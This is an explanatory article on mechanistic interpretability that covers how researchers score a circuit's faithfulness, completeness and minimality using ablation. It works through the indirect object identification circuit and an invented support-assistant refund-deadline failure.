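# Measuring how much of a model failure an identified circuit accounts for

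## Circuits, ablation and the question of how much is explained

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks' internal computations produce their outputs. One of its main products is the *circuit*, a subset of a model's components and the connections between them that researchers claim produces a given behavior. The behavior may be a skill, such as adding two numbers, or a failure, such as giving a customer a wrong fact. A circuit for a failure is a proposed diagnosis, which can be correct but explain only part of the failure. Researchers have therefore developed scores that measure how much of a behavior a circuit accounts for.

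All of these scores come from the same kind of experiment, in which researchers overwrite some of the model's internal activity while it runs and observe how the output changes.

### The model as a graph

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. If one token's logit exceeds another's by *d*, the first token is e^*d* times as probable as the second.

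Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. For each token position, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, the *residual stream*, and updates it layer by layer. *Attention heads* move information between positions, such as a name from the beginning of a sentence to the end. *MLP blocks* (multilayer perceptrons) transform the information at each position separately. Every component reads from the residual stream and adds its output back in. At any layer, the stream equals the numbers that represent the input token plus the outputs of all the components so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

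Because the outputs are added together, whatever one component writes can reach any later component directly. The model can therefore be drawn as a graph in which the nodes are components and an edge runs from each component to every later one that can read its output. A circuit is a subgraph, and its *complement* is everything in the model that is not in the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, include the words "is alleged to" in their definition of a circuit, which is sensible because drawing a subgraph does not show what it does.

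Researchers choose how finely to divide a model into the nodes of a graph. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks across its 12 layers. The five newer models in the main experiments of *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have between 234 and 1,188 such components. When the nodes are individual neurons inside the MLP blocks, the same models have between 229,376 and 350,208 nodes. *Zoom In*, an earlier paper, defines circuits in terms of features, which are directions in a layer's activation space and need not line up with any single neuron.

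### The indirect object identification circuit

Most of the scores go back to a study of one small model on one narrow task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) examined how GPT-2 small continues the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). It can be solved by finding the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues traced this procedure to 26 attention heads in seven classes. Three duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred before, and two previous-token heads and four induction heads detect the same thing by a different route. Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry the result to the end of the sentence, where it steers three name mover heads away from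 "John". The name movers then copy the remaining name to the output. Two negative name movers do the opposite, lowering the logit of the name they attend to. The last eight heads, the backup name movers, contribute little until the regular name movers are disabled. The study did not investigate the MLP blocks and left them intact in all the main experiments, although the model cannot do the task when every MLP block after the first layer is removed. On its own, the circuit achieves 87% of the full model's performance by the study's measure.

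### Ablation and counterfactual inputs

*Ablating* a component means overwriting its activation, the numbers it outputs on a given input, to remove the information it carries. The unablated parts downstream then recompute from the altered value. Researchers mostly use one of three replacement values.

*Zero ablation* replaces a component's output with zeros. It is the easiest method, but its results are the hardest to interpret. Zero has no special meaning inside a network, and later components may rely on the average output of an earlier one as a constant, so zeroing that output can disrupt computations unrelated to the behavior.

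Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they replaced activations with zeros, so they used *mean ablation*, which replaces a component's activation with its average over a reference set of inputs. Averaging removes information that varies across the set and keeps what is constant, so the choice of reference set determines what the ablation deletes. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so averaging over those sentences would have preserved the fact that a name repeats, which is half of the solution. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences of the same form with three different names, like "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". In these sentences, no name repeats and neither of the first two names is the correct answer, but the grammar is intact.

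Mean ablation also has a weakness, because the mean may be a value that no real input produces. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, give the example of a component whose activations all lie on a circle, with their mean at the center. *Resample ablation* avoids this problem by using the activation from a run of the model on one other input.

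In a controlled experiment, that other input is a *counterfactual input*, which is close to the original but makes the model behave differently. (Many papers call it the corrupted input, and the original the clean one.) The choice of counterfactual determines which information is removed. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Replacing activations with those from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark. Using activations from an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt instead locates the components that store the prompt's language, and may not affect recall of the fact.

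Swapping activations between two inputs does not reveal the components that handle what the inputs have in common. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two prompts, one asking which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asking the same about Joe Biden. Swapping activations between them finds the components that distinguish the two politicians, but not the components that make the answer a country, although the answer depends on those too. An account of a failure has the same limit. The circuit explains why the model failed on one prompt and not on another, so the explanation depends on which prompt was chosen for comparison.

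Researchers also choose whether to ablate nodes or edges. Ablating a node alters the value that every later component receives, while ablating an edge alters it only for the component at the far end. Miller and colleagues found that such choices can considerably change the score of the same circuit.

### Logit difference

Researchers usually measure the behavior with the *logit difference*, which is the model's logit for one answer token minus its logit for a rival token. On the IOI task, this is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small across 100,000 sentences, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 on a single sentence makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

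Rai and colleagues recommend this measure over the logit or the probability of one token because subtraction cancels irrelevant effects. For example, it cancels the contribution of a component that raises the logits of all names equally, since that component does not affect the choice between two of them. Probabilities can also hide components that suppress the correct answer, which is a serious drawback when studying an error.

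In the IOI study, the behavior was a success, so the logit difference was the correct token's logit minus the wrong token's. For a failure, it is clearer to subtract the correct token's logit from the wrong token's. A positive difference then means that the model favors the wrong answer, and a circuit for the failure is one that increases the difference.

### Running the circuit alone, and removing it

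Once researchers have a circuit, an ablation method and a measure, they can ablate either the circuit or its complement, which is the rest of the model. If they ablate the complement, only the circuit still responds normally to the input, and the circuit is *sufficient* for the behavior if the behavior survives. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a model trained on proteins, uses the crudest form of this test, setting every component outside the proposed circuit to zero. If they instead ablate the circuit and the behavior disappears, the circuit is *necessary*. Both properties come in degrees, and Barez and colleagues note that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

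The sufficiency and necessity tests measure different things, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain with logic gates. Suppose a wrong answer can arise by two routes through the model, either of which is enough to produce it (an OR gate). One route will pass the sufficiency test but fail the necessity test, because the other still produces the wrong answer when that route is removed. If the error instead needs both routes (an AND gate), removing either one eliminates the error, but neither produces it alone.

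Real models contain both patterns. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads, which write the answer, the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads compensated. Judged by ablation alone, the name movers would look almost irrelevant. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which traces how four models distinguish living from non-living things, reports the opposite mismatch. The circuits that could reproduce the behavior were often large and spread out, but ablating only the 20 highest-ranked edges destroyed most of it. Those edges are a bottleneck within a larger mechanism.

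In a variant of the sufficiency test, the researcher runs the model on the counterfactual input and inserts the circuit's activations from the original run, instead of ablating the complement. This variant needs more care because a component can pass it easily, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy example. Their imaginary circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an attention head that carries "Nobel" forward and a later neuron that combines the two words. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its saved activation already reflects the head's output. In the same way, a component near the output can look sufficient for a failure when the error began much earlier.

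### Why components that matter may not account for a failure

A component matters to a behavior if interfering with it changes the behavior, which is a low bar. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) demonstrated this with the processor of an early Atari games console, which engineers understand completely. The study simulated the chip, removed its transistors one at a time, and checked whether it could still start each of three video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, but they were not specific to that game. Transistors implement simple functions such as addition, and one game happens to need a function that the others don't. The experiment correctly identified which transistors were necessary for each game,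 but this explained almost nothing about how the chip runs a game.

In a language model, ablating a circuit can remove a failure even if the circuit isn't specific to that failure. Ablating the heads an assistant uses to read numbers, for example, will remove its wrong number but also all its right ones. Li and Subramani found something similar. When they used attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes, ablating the circuit for one task damaged an unrelated task about as much as ablating the unrelated task's own circuit did.

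Finding components and checking an explanation are separate tasks, which Heimersheim and Nanda call exploratory and confirmatory. Exploration usually alters one component at a time and produces a list of candidates. Confirmation ablates everything not on that list at once and checks whether the behavior remains, using prompts that vary everything mentioned in the explanation. Only confirmation can show that the list is too short. An analysis that stops after exploration may find a real causal pathway but, as Barez and colleagues warn, cannot establish whether it is the mechanism or one of several that jointly produce the behavior.

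Failures add another difficulty, because researchers have mostly built and tested circuits on tasks that the model performs well. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) points out that an explanation of how a model succeeds at a task need not explain why it sometimes fails. If the full model gives a wrong answer and the circuit, run alone, gives the right one, the circuit may still be an excellent summary of the task. But it can't explain the error, because whatever caused the error is in the part that the researcher ablated.

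### An invented example: the refund deadline

The following case and its numbers are invented to make the later calculations concrete. A company runs a support assistant built on a language model. Each prompt contains the current refund policy, which allows 30 days, and an archived policy that allowed 60. When asked for the deadline, the assistant answers "60", and the company has logged 200 prompts where this happened.

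The behavior to explain is the assistant's preference for "60" over "30", so the logit difference is the logit of "60" minus the logit of "30". The example assumes that each number is a single token, but some models split numbers into digits. Zhang and colleagues left Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 out of their subtraction task for this reason. For such a model, the comparison would be between "6" and "3".

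The counterfactual input for each prompt is the same text with the archived figure changed from 60 to 30. The assistant gives the right deadline on this input, and resample ablation takes its replacement activations from that run. On the 200 logged prompts, the average logit difference is 2.0 in the full model. On a single prompt, a difference of 2.0 makes "60" about seven times as probable as "30". Ablating everything, including the representation of the input tokens, reproduces the counterfactual run, where the average is -1.0, which favors the right answer.

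Without the information from the archived policy, the logit difference would favour "30" by 1.0. Something inside the model therefore shifts it by 3.0 in the wrong direction, so the failure is larger than the figure of 2.0. The engineer suspects a small group of attention heads that copy the number from the archived policy into the answer, and needs to measure how much of the 3.0 shift they account for.

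## Faithfulness: how much of the behavior the circuit reproduces alone

The engineer in the refund example can test the suspected attention heads by ablating everything else in the model and running the 200 logged prompts again. If the average logit difference is 1.4, compared with 2.0 in the full model, the heads alone still favor "60" but reproduce the error in a weaker form. *Faithfulness* is the score for how much of the behavior a circuit reproduces on its own. Researchers calculate it differently, so the same 1.4 can count as 70% or 80%.

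### The original definition

Wang and colleagues defined faithfulness as a distance. They wrote F(C) for the average logit difference when only the circuit C responds normally to the input, and F(M) for the average in the full model M. The faithfulness of the circuit is then

|F(M) − F(C)|

For the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, this distance is 0.46, which is 13% of the full model's average logit difference of 3.56. The 87% figure is the remaining share.

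When faithfulness is measured as a distance, a perfect circuit scores 0 and lower is better. Many later papers use the same name for a ratio, where a perfect circuit scores 1. A faithfulness of 0.1 can therefore describe a nearly perfect circuit or a very poor one, depending on which measure the paper uses.

The distance also has no sign, and the effects of a circuit's omissions can cancel out. For comparison, Wang and colleagues built a cruder circuit without the backup name movers or the negative name movers. Its distance was only 0.1, so by this measure it matched the model better than the full circuit did. Presumably the loss of the negative name movers offset the loss of heads that raise the correct name's logit. The cruder circuit's weakness appeared only in a test of completeness, when Wang and colleagues knocked out further heads in both the circuit and the model.

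### What the baseline does

The 87% figure comes from dividing by 3.56, which treats a logit difference of zero as the point where the circuit explains nothing. That is reasonable for the IOI task, where the three-name sentences used for ablation carry no hint about which name is right. On other tasks, a model with everything ablated may still prefer one answer. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, subtract that preference from both the circuit's score and the model's:

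*f* = (*m*(C) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(M) − *m*(∅))

Here *m* is the performance measure, such as the average logit difference, and ∅ is the *empty circuit*, meaning the model with every component ablated. Marks and colleagues used mean ablation, and they call *m*(∅) the model's "prior" performance because it reflects the task in general but no particular input. The recovered fraction *f* is 0 for a circuit that scores the same as the empty circuit and 1 for a circuit that scores the same as the full model.

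In the refund example, the logit difference is −1.0 for the fully ablated model, 1.4 for the circuit alone, and 2.0 for the full model. The circuit therefore recovers 2.4 of the 3.0 difference between the ablated and full models, or 80%. Without subtracting the ablated baseline, faithfulness would be 1.4 divided by 2.0, or 70%.

| What runs normally | Logit difference | Without baseline | Recovered fraction |
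|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 2.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Suspected heads | 1.4 | 70% | 80% |
| A circuit that leaves the answers tied | 0.0 | 0% | 33% |
| Nothing | −1.0 | −50% | 0% |

The version with the baseline suits this failure better because it measures the circuit's effect against the whole shift of 3.0. A circuit that only brings the two answers level produces a third of that shift.

The formula can also be written as one minus a ratio:

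*f* = 1 − (*m*(M) − *m*(C)) / (*m*(M) − *m*(∅))

The numerator of the fraction is the gap between the model and the circuit, which is 0.6 here. The denominator is the distance from the baseline to the full model, which does not depend on the circuit. If the fully ablated assistant had favored "60" by 1.0, the same gap would give a recovered fraction of 40%. If it had favored "30" by 10, the recovered fraction would be 95%. Almost any circuit scores well when the baseline is far from the full model, while a close baseline magnifies every discrepancy. Since the baseline depends on the ablation method, recovered fractions are comparable only when researchers use the same method.

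### Scores above 100% and near zero

Some published scores fall far outside the range between 0 and 1 that a "share of the behavior" should have. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) studied sentence openings that allow two readings. If a comma follows "After the politician signed the bill", the bill is the thing signed, while "was" would start a new clause about the bill. They looked for the internal features that tip a model toward one continuation. In Pythia-70m, a very small model, their circuit of 65 features for sentences of this kind had a recovered fraction of 3.48. A circuit of 155 features for openings like "The guitarist knew the song" scored 0.20. In the larger Gemma-2-2b, the corresponding scores were 0.23 and 0.07.

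A score of 3.48 means that the circuit, run alone, moves the logit difference about three and a half times as far from the baseline as the full model does, so the score can't be read as the share of the behavior that the circuit explains. Hanna and Mueller think the circuit lacks many of the features that push the logit difference back toward the baseline. The score moved toward 1, with some reversals, as they added features with weaker effects, which supports this explanation. Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia and over a thousand in Gemma, more than they could label by hand.

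A circuit that scores 0.07 recovers 7% of the behavior, so alone it does little more than the fully ablated model. Its features can still be used to reverse the model's preference. Hanna and Mueller took features from a Gemma circuit with this score that detect grammatical subjects, objects and certain verbs, and forced them on or off to favor the reading that the model normally disfavors. A period became more probable than "was", although both ended up improbable.

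These scores also include the contribution of early layers left intact outside the circuit. Many early features only detect a particular word, and a detector for a word that occurs in only one sentence may be left out of the circuit. Hanna and Mueller therefore kept all the features running in Pythia's embeddings and first layer, and in Gemma's first three layers. Marks and colleagues similarly evaluated only the later two-thirds of each circuit.

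A recovered fraction can also exceed 1 because its denominator is small, and the risk is greatest when researchers calculate a ratio for each prompt and then average the ratios. On one prompt from the refund log, the baseline is −1.0, the circuit scores 1.4 and the model scores 2.0, so the ratio is 0.8. On another, where the model barely makes the error, the baseline is 0.0, the circuit scores 0.6 and the model scores 0.1, so the ratio is 6.0. The average of the two ratios is 3.4. For the same circuit and prompts, dividing the circuit's total shift from baseline by the model's total shift gives 3.0 over 3.1, or 0.97.

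Hanna and Mueller averaged per-sentence ratios, while Marks and colleagues averaged the numerators and denominators separately before dividing. A model's preference may be weak on ambiguous sentences, so small denominators could have contributed to the faithfulness score of 3.48. But the score moved toward 1 as the circuit grew, which suggests that missing features were the larger cause.

### Raising the behavior or matching the model

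The overshooting circuit raises the question of what faithfulness is for. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that researchers use the word for two different goals. One is to find the components that increase a behavior, and the other is to find every component that affects it, including those that oppose it.

The refund assistant probably has components of both kinds. Some heads copy "60" from the archived policy, and others may read the current policy and push toward "30". Suppose the copying heads alone score 3.5, a recovered fraction of 1.5, and adding the opposing heads lowers the score to 1.9 and the fraction to 0.97. The copying heads are enough to show an engineer where the wrong number comes from. To explain why the model favored it by 2.0, the engineer also needs the opposing heads, because their weakness may contribute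 as much to the failure as the strength of the copying.

Mueller and colleagues split faithfulness into two scores. Both start from the fact that most discovery methods rank components by importance and then cut the list at some threshold, so one method yields a whole series of circuits. If C_*k* is the circuit containing a proportion *k* of the model's edges, the scores are

CPR = ∫ *f*(C_*k*) d*k* and CMD = ∫ |1 − *f*(C_*k*)| d*k*, with *k* running from 0 to 1.

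CPR, the *integrated circuit performance ratio*, is the area under the curve of recovered fraction against circuit size, and higher is better. CMD, the *integrated circuit-model distance*, is the area between that curve and the line at 1, and 0 is perfect. A recovered fraction of 1.5 therefore improves CPR but worsens CMD. Mueller and colleagues suggest CMD for explaining the full algorithm behind a behavior, including an undesirable one, so it is the more natural choice for analyzing a failure.

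The benchmark measures *f* at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and joins the points with straight lines. A ranking that recovers nothing until the whole model is included would therefore get a CMD of about 0.75 rather than 1, because the last line slopes from 0 at half the edges to 1 at all of them. The random rankings in the benchmark scored between 0.68 and 0.75. Half the area also comes from circuits with more than half the edges, which nobody would offer as explanations.

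The method that did best overall uses the model's gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each edge. On the IOI task, its CMD was between 0.01 and 0.04 in all four models tested. On the harder of two sets of school science questions, it was 0.22 in Llama-3.1 8B. Methods that ranked whole nodes did worse on those questions, scoring 0.67 or higher, compared with 0.74 for a random ranking. This is partly because including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges, so these circuits can't be as sparse. Another method, which learns which edges to keep by trying to preserve the model's output, was competitive on CMD but less so on CPR.

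CPR and CMD evaluate discovery methods. To judge one particular circuit, a researcher needs *f* at that circuit's size, though the rest of the curve is useful context. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova et al., 2026) found that a small subgraph, mostly from the early layers, can reconstruct the most probable part of a model's output distribution. A logit difference compares two tokens that are usually both in that part, so a small circuit that scores high on logit difference may be less remarkable than it looks.

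### Loss recovered by learned features

So far, the nodes of a circuit have mostly been components of the model's architecture, such as attention heads. These are often hard to interpret because a single head or MLP block does many unrelated jobs. Researchers therefore also build circuits from learned features, like those in the sentence study. They usually find these features with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that learns to approximate a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The approximation is never exact, so an activation *x* equals the reconstruction plus an error term, which contains the part of the computation that the features don't capture.

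The standard check on a dictionary is *loss recovered*, which takes three runs of the model on ordinary text, as *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) sets out. Each run yields a cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. The first run uses the original activations, the second puts the autoencoder's reconstruction in their place at one layer, and the third sets them to zero. Then

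loss recovered = (L_zero − L_reconstructed) / (L_zero − L_original)

This score is the recovered fraction with zero ablation as the baseline, which performs far worse than the full model. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 normally and 12.0 with one layer's activations set to zero. A reconstruction that raises the loss to 2.18 scores 98.2%, even if an increase of 0.18 is serious.

The losses in that example are invented, but the percentage is real. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations, and it recovered 98.2% of the loss. They objected to this measure because even a very poor explanation can score highly on it, and proposed measuring how much training compute a language model would need to reach the same loss. With the same autoencoder's reconstruction in place, GPT-4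 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

Both figures are averages over general text, so a dictionary could lack the features behind a rare failure without visibly affecting either one.

Marks and colleagues treated the errors as nodes that a circuit may include alongside the features. They tested whether models match a verb to its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". With error nodes allowed, about 100 nodes recovered most of the behavior in Pythia-70M, and about 500 did so in Gemma-2-2B. But an error node is a long list of numbers with no interpretation, so including one improves the score without explaining anything. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the best score any circuit could reach, while removing those for the attention and MLP outputs did less damage.

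To keep the labeling manageable, they interpreted even smaller circuits, with 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Each had a recovered fraction of 0.21, so their account of how the models track the subject, though clear and plausible, describes circuits that recover only about a fifth of the behavior.

### Scores for attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) replaced a model's MLP blocks with a *cross-layer transcoder*, a network that learns to imitate the blocks using sparse features, each of which reads from one layer and can write to all later ones. The resulting *replacement model* is a demanding test of the features because errors accumulate from layer to layer. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement model with the largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts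 that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's errors back in and hold the model's attention patterns fixed. The output then matches the original model's exactly, regardless of what the features capture, so an ordinary faithfulness score would always be perfect. The relevant measure is how much of the output depends on the errors.

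They measure this on an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the errors and the candidate output tokens, and each edge is the direct effect of one node on another. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on every other, along paths of any length, is

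B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Two scores follow from this, and *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines both in words. The *replacement score* is the fraction of the paths from input to output that run entirely through features. The *completeness score* is the fraction of each node's input that comes from features or input tokens rather than errors, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. This is unrelated to the other sense of completeness, which is whether a circuit contains everything the model uses.

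On one example prompt, a graph from a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. A graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement score is lower than the completeness score because it counts only paths with no errors at any step. If features supply 80% of the input at every step, 64% of two-step paths are free of errors, and 51% of three-step paths. Separate transcoders tend to produce longer paths, averaging 3.7 steps against 2.3 on another example, which would account for most of the difference between the two replacement scores.

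Full graphs are too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues prune them and count the removed nodes as errors. For one prompt, the completeness score was 0.87 for a graph of 236 nodes, 0.70 for one of 55 nodes, and 0.58 for one of 27 nodes. They do not score the even simpler diagrams that illustrate their findings, because these omit necessary but dull parts, such as features that only indicate that the prompt is a math problem.

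The fixed attention patterns are a more serious limitation for analyzing failures. The graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. The graph traces the answer "B" to the "B" in the list of options but omits how the model recognized 1945 as the right year. A graph of the refund failure would probably connect "60" in the archived policy to "60" in the answer but omit why the model attended to the wrong policy. Its scores could still be high, because leaving out the cause of the attention patterns lowers neither score.

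Failures often occur on unusual inputs, which a dictionary trained on ordinary text represents worst. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, and the researchers could not find where the refusal began.

A high score also does not establish that the original model works the way the graph suggests. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same change to the activations in both models. One layer later, the effects were similar in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the discrepancies grew substantially over further layers.

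Completeness and replacement scores are hard to compare between papers because some papers use the same names for different quantities. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines them as the shares of influence that come through features already sorted into labeled groups, so features outside the groups lower the scores. Even with the definitions unchanged, *Turn-Averaged SAEs* found that both scores rose as conversations went from two turns to six, though it does not establish why. A higher score on a longer prompt therefore doesn't by itself indicate a better explanation.

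### Circuits of individual neurons

The errors come from the learned dictionary, so a circuit built from the model's own neurons has no such errors. Researchers had mostly rejected neurons as too numerous and too hard to interpret. Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons in Pythia and about 50,000 in Gemma to recover half of the verb-agreement behavior, compared with at most a few hundred features.

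Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, overturned this result on the same verb-agreement tasks, using Llama 3.1 8B. For each task, they selected neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others. About 200 MLP neurons alone gave a recovered fraction close to 1, and ablating them removed nearly all of the behavior. These circuits were as small as those made from SAE features.

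Two changes closed the gap between neuron circuits and SAE-feature circuits. Earlier comparisons had counted the individual numbers in an MLP block's output as neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the block, before it mixes them to form the output. A nonlinear function acts on each of these activations separately, which gives each one a better chance of having a role of its own. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each neuron's importance closed the rest of the gap. The neuron circuits' earlier score was therefore due more to the choice of units and the search method than to the model. A low recovered fraction for any circuit could have the same explanation.

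The result has limits for investigating a failure. Verb agreement is a simple task that the model does well, and a circuit made only of MLP neurons can't include attention heads, which are the suspected cause in the refund case. Identifying the neurons is also easier than identifying how they work together. When Arora and colleagues kept only selected connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to recover just over 80% of the behavior.

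Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they traced 257 neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. They sorted these 23 into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and changing the activity of five of the groups altered the model's top answer.

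## Completeness and minimality: what the circuit omits and what it does not need

When either of two paths through a model is enough to produce its answer, a circuit that includes only the first path has a recovered fraction of 100%, even though it omits half of the mechanism. Measuring faithfulness can't reveal this omission because it involves ablating the second path.

Wang and colleagues used this example to introduce two more criteria. A circuit is *complete* if it contains everything the model uses for the behavior, and *minimal* if it contains nothing the behavior doesn't need. When the behavior is a failure, completeness usually matters more, because a repair that misses a path can leave the error in place.

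### The incompleteness score

A missing path becomes visible when a researcher damages the circuit and the full model in the same way. In the example, removing the first path from the circuit leaves nothing, so the behavior disappears. Removing it from the full model leaves the second path, so the behavior survives. For any set K of components in the circuit C, the *incompleteness score* measures this mismatch:

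|F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)|

Here F is the average logit difference, C ∖ K is the circuit without K, and M ∖ K is the full model without K. A complete circuit has a small score for every choice of K.

The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues searched for revealing ones in three ways. They drew ten subsets at random, knocked out whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers, and ran a greedy search. The greedy search built the subset K one head at a time. At each step, it took a small random sample of heads and added the one that increased the score most.

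Random subsets and whole classes gave only small scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. The greedy search then found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. (The circuit's faithfulness is also 87%, by coincidence.) The sets it found were hard to interpret. One combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, which doesn't make it clear what the circuit lacks.

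The cruder IOI circuit, which leaves out the backup and negative name movers, had scored better on faithfulness than the full circuit. But when the same heads were knocked out of the model and the cruder circuit, either at random or a whole class at a time, the model often did much better, which showed that the circuit was incomplete. These tests distinguished the cruder circuit from the full one, but a greedy search found similarly large gaps in both. A small incompleteness score therefore means little unless researchers also report how thoroughly they searched for knockouts that would produce a large one.

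Later circuits have also fallen short on this test. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) applied random and whole-group knockouts to a circuit that Llama-7B uses to track entities in a text, and found that the circuit was not perfectly complete.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers while checking whether they had missed any ordinary ones. Knocking out all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, so they repeated their search on the model with those heads knocked out. They kept the eight strongest heads that had no other role in the circuit, a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. Only four of the eight closely resemble name movers. The negative name movers also pushed against the right answer less than before, and one began to push toward it.

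An ordinary importance ranking can easily miss backup heads. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that as long as the rest of the model is intact, a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it. Their method ablates each candidate with the main components in place and again with them removed, then ranks candidates by how much the effect grows. On the IOI task, this ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

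Gong and colleagues also measured how much the backups take over from the name movers. On their prompts, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they repeated the removal but held the backups at their normal outputs, so that the backups could not respond, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

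This version of the incompleteness score compares how much performance drops in the circuit and in the model when the name movers are removed. A circuit without the backups scored 0.47. Adding the eight highest-ranked heads reduced the score to 0.24, slightly better than the documented circuit's 0.30. Adding heads chosen by another method reduced it to 0.18, but knocking out those heads had effects much less like those of knocking out the real backups, so a low incompleteness score can come from adding the wrong components.

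Backup heads are one case of *self-repair*, in which later components compensate for an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating a whole attention layer caused another layer to increase its effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several model families when they ablated single heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3.

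The repair was usually partial and varied widely between tokens, sometimes exceeding what the head had contributed. It also doesn't always involve a dedicated backup. Models rescale the residual stream before computing the logits, so when an ablation makes the stream smaller, the rescaling amplifies whatever remains. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this step. The rescaling doesn't produce the IOI backups, since Gong and colleagues could identify them even more clearly when they held it fixed.

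Self-repair makes it harder to decide which component is responsible for an output, a question that *The Hydra Effect* raises but leaves open. If a backup component was dormant when an assistant gave a wrong answer, it did not help produce that answer. But if an engineer disables the components that did, the backup may produce the same error. An explanation of the logged failures can therefore omit the backup, but a plan to prevent such failures has to account for it.

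One way to look for backups is to remove the circuit and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* does this for the circuits that distinguish living from non-living things, rerunning the same discovery method on the connections that remain after each circuit is removed. In all four models, the best circuits found this way recovered almost nothing, which is good evidence against a compact backup. The search could still have missed a backup that is spread over a very large number of connections or that appears only on other kinds of text.

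### The minimality score

Redundancy also complicates the test for unnecessary components. In the model with two parallel paths, a component's role appears only once the other path is gone. Wang and colleagues therefore test a component *v* after first removing some other set K from the circuit:

|F(C ∖ (K ∪ {*v*})) − F(C ∖ K)|

A circuit is minimal if, for each of its components, this *minimality score* is high for at least one K.

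Every node in the IOI circuit passed the minimality test, scoring at least 1% of the original logit difference. For most heads, a suitable set K of other nodes to remove was the rest of the head's own class. For example, removing all four S-inhibition heads left the circuit with a logit difference of 0.24, and putting one back raised it to 1.01. Two of the backup heads barely passed. Even with all the name movers and negative name movers disabled, removing either backup lowered the logit difference only from 0.45 to 0.41.

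The score is an absolute value, so it also counts components that work against the behavior. With one negative name mover removed, removing the other raised the logit difference from 3.13 to 4.07. Both heads are "needed" in the sense that the circuit behaves differently without them.

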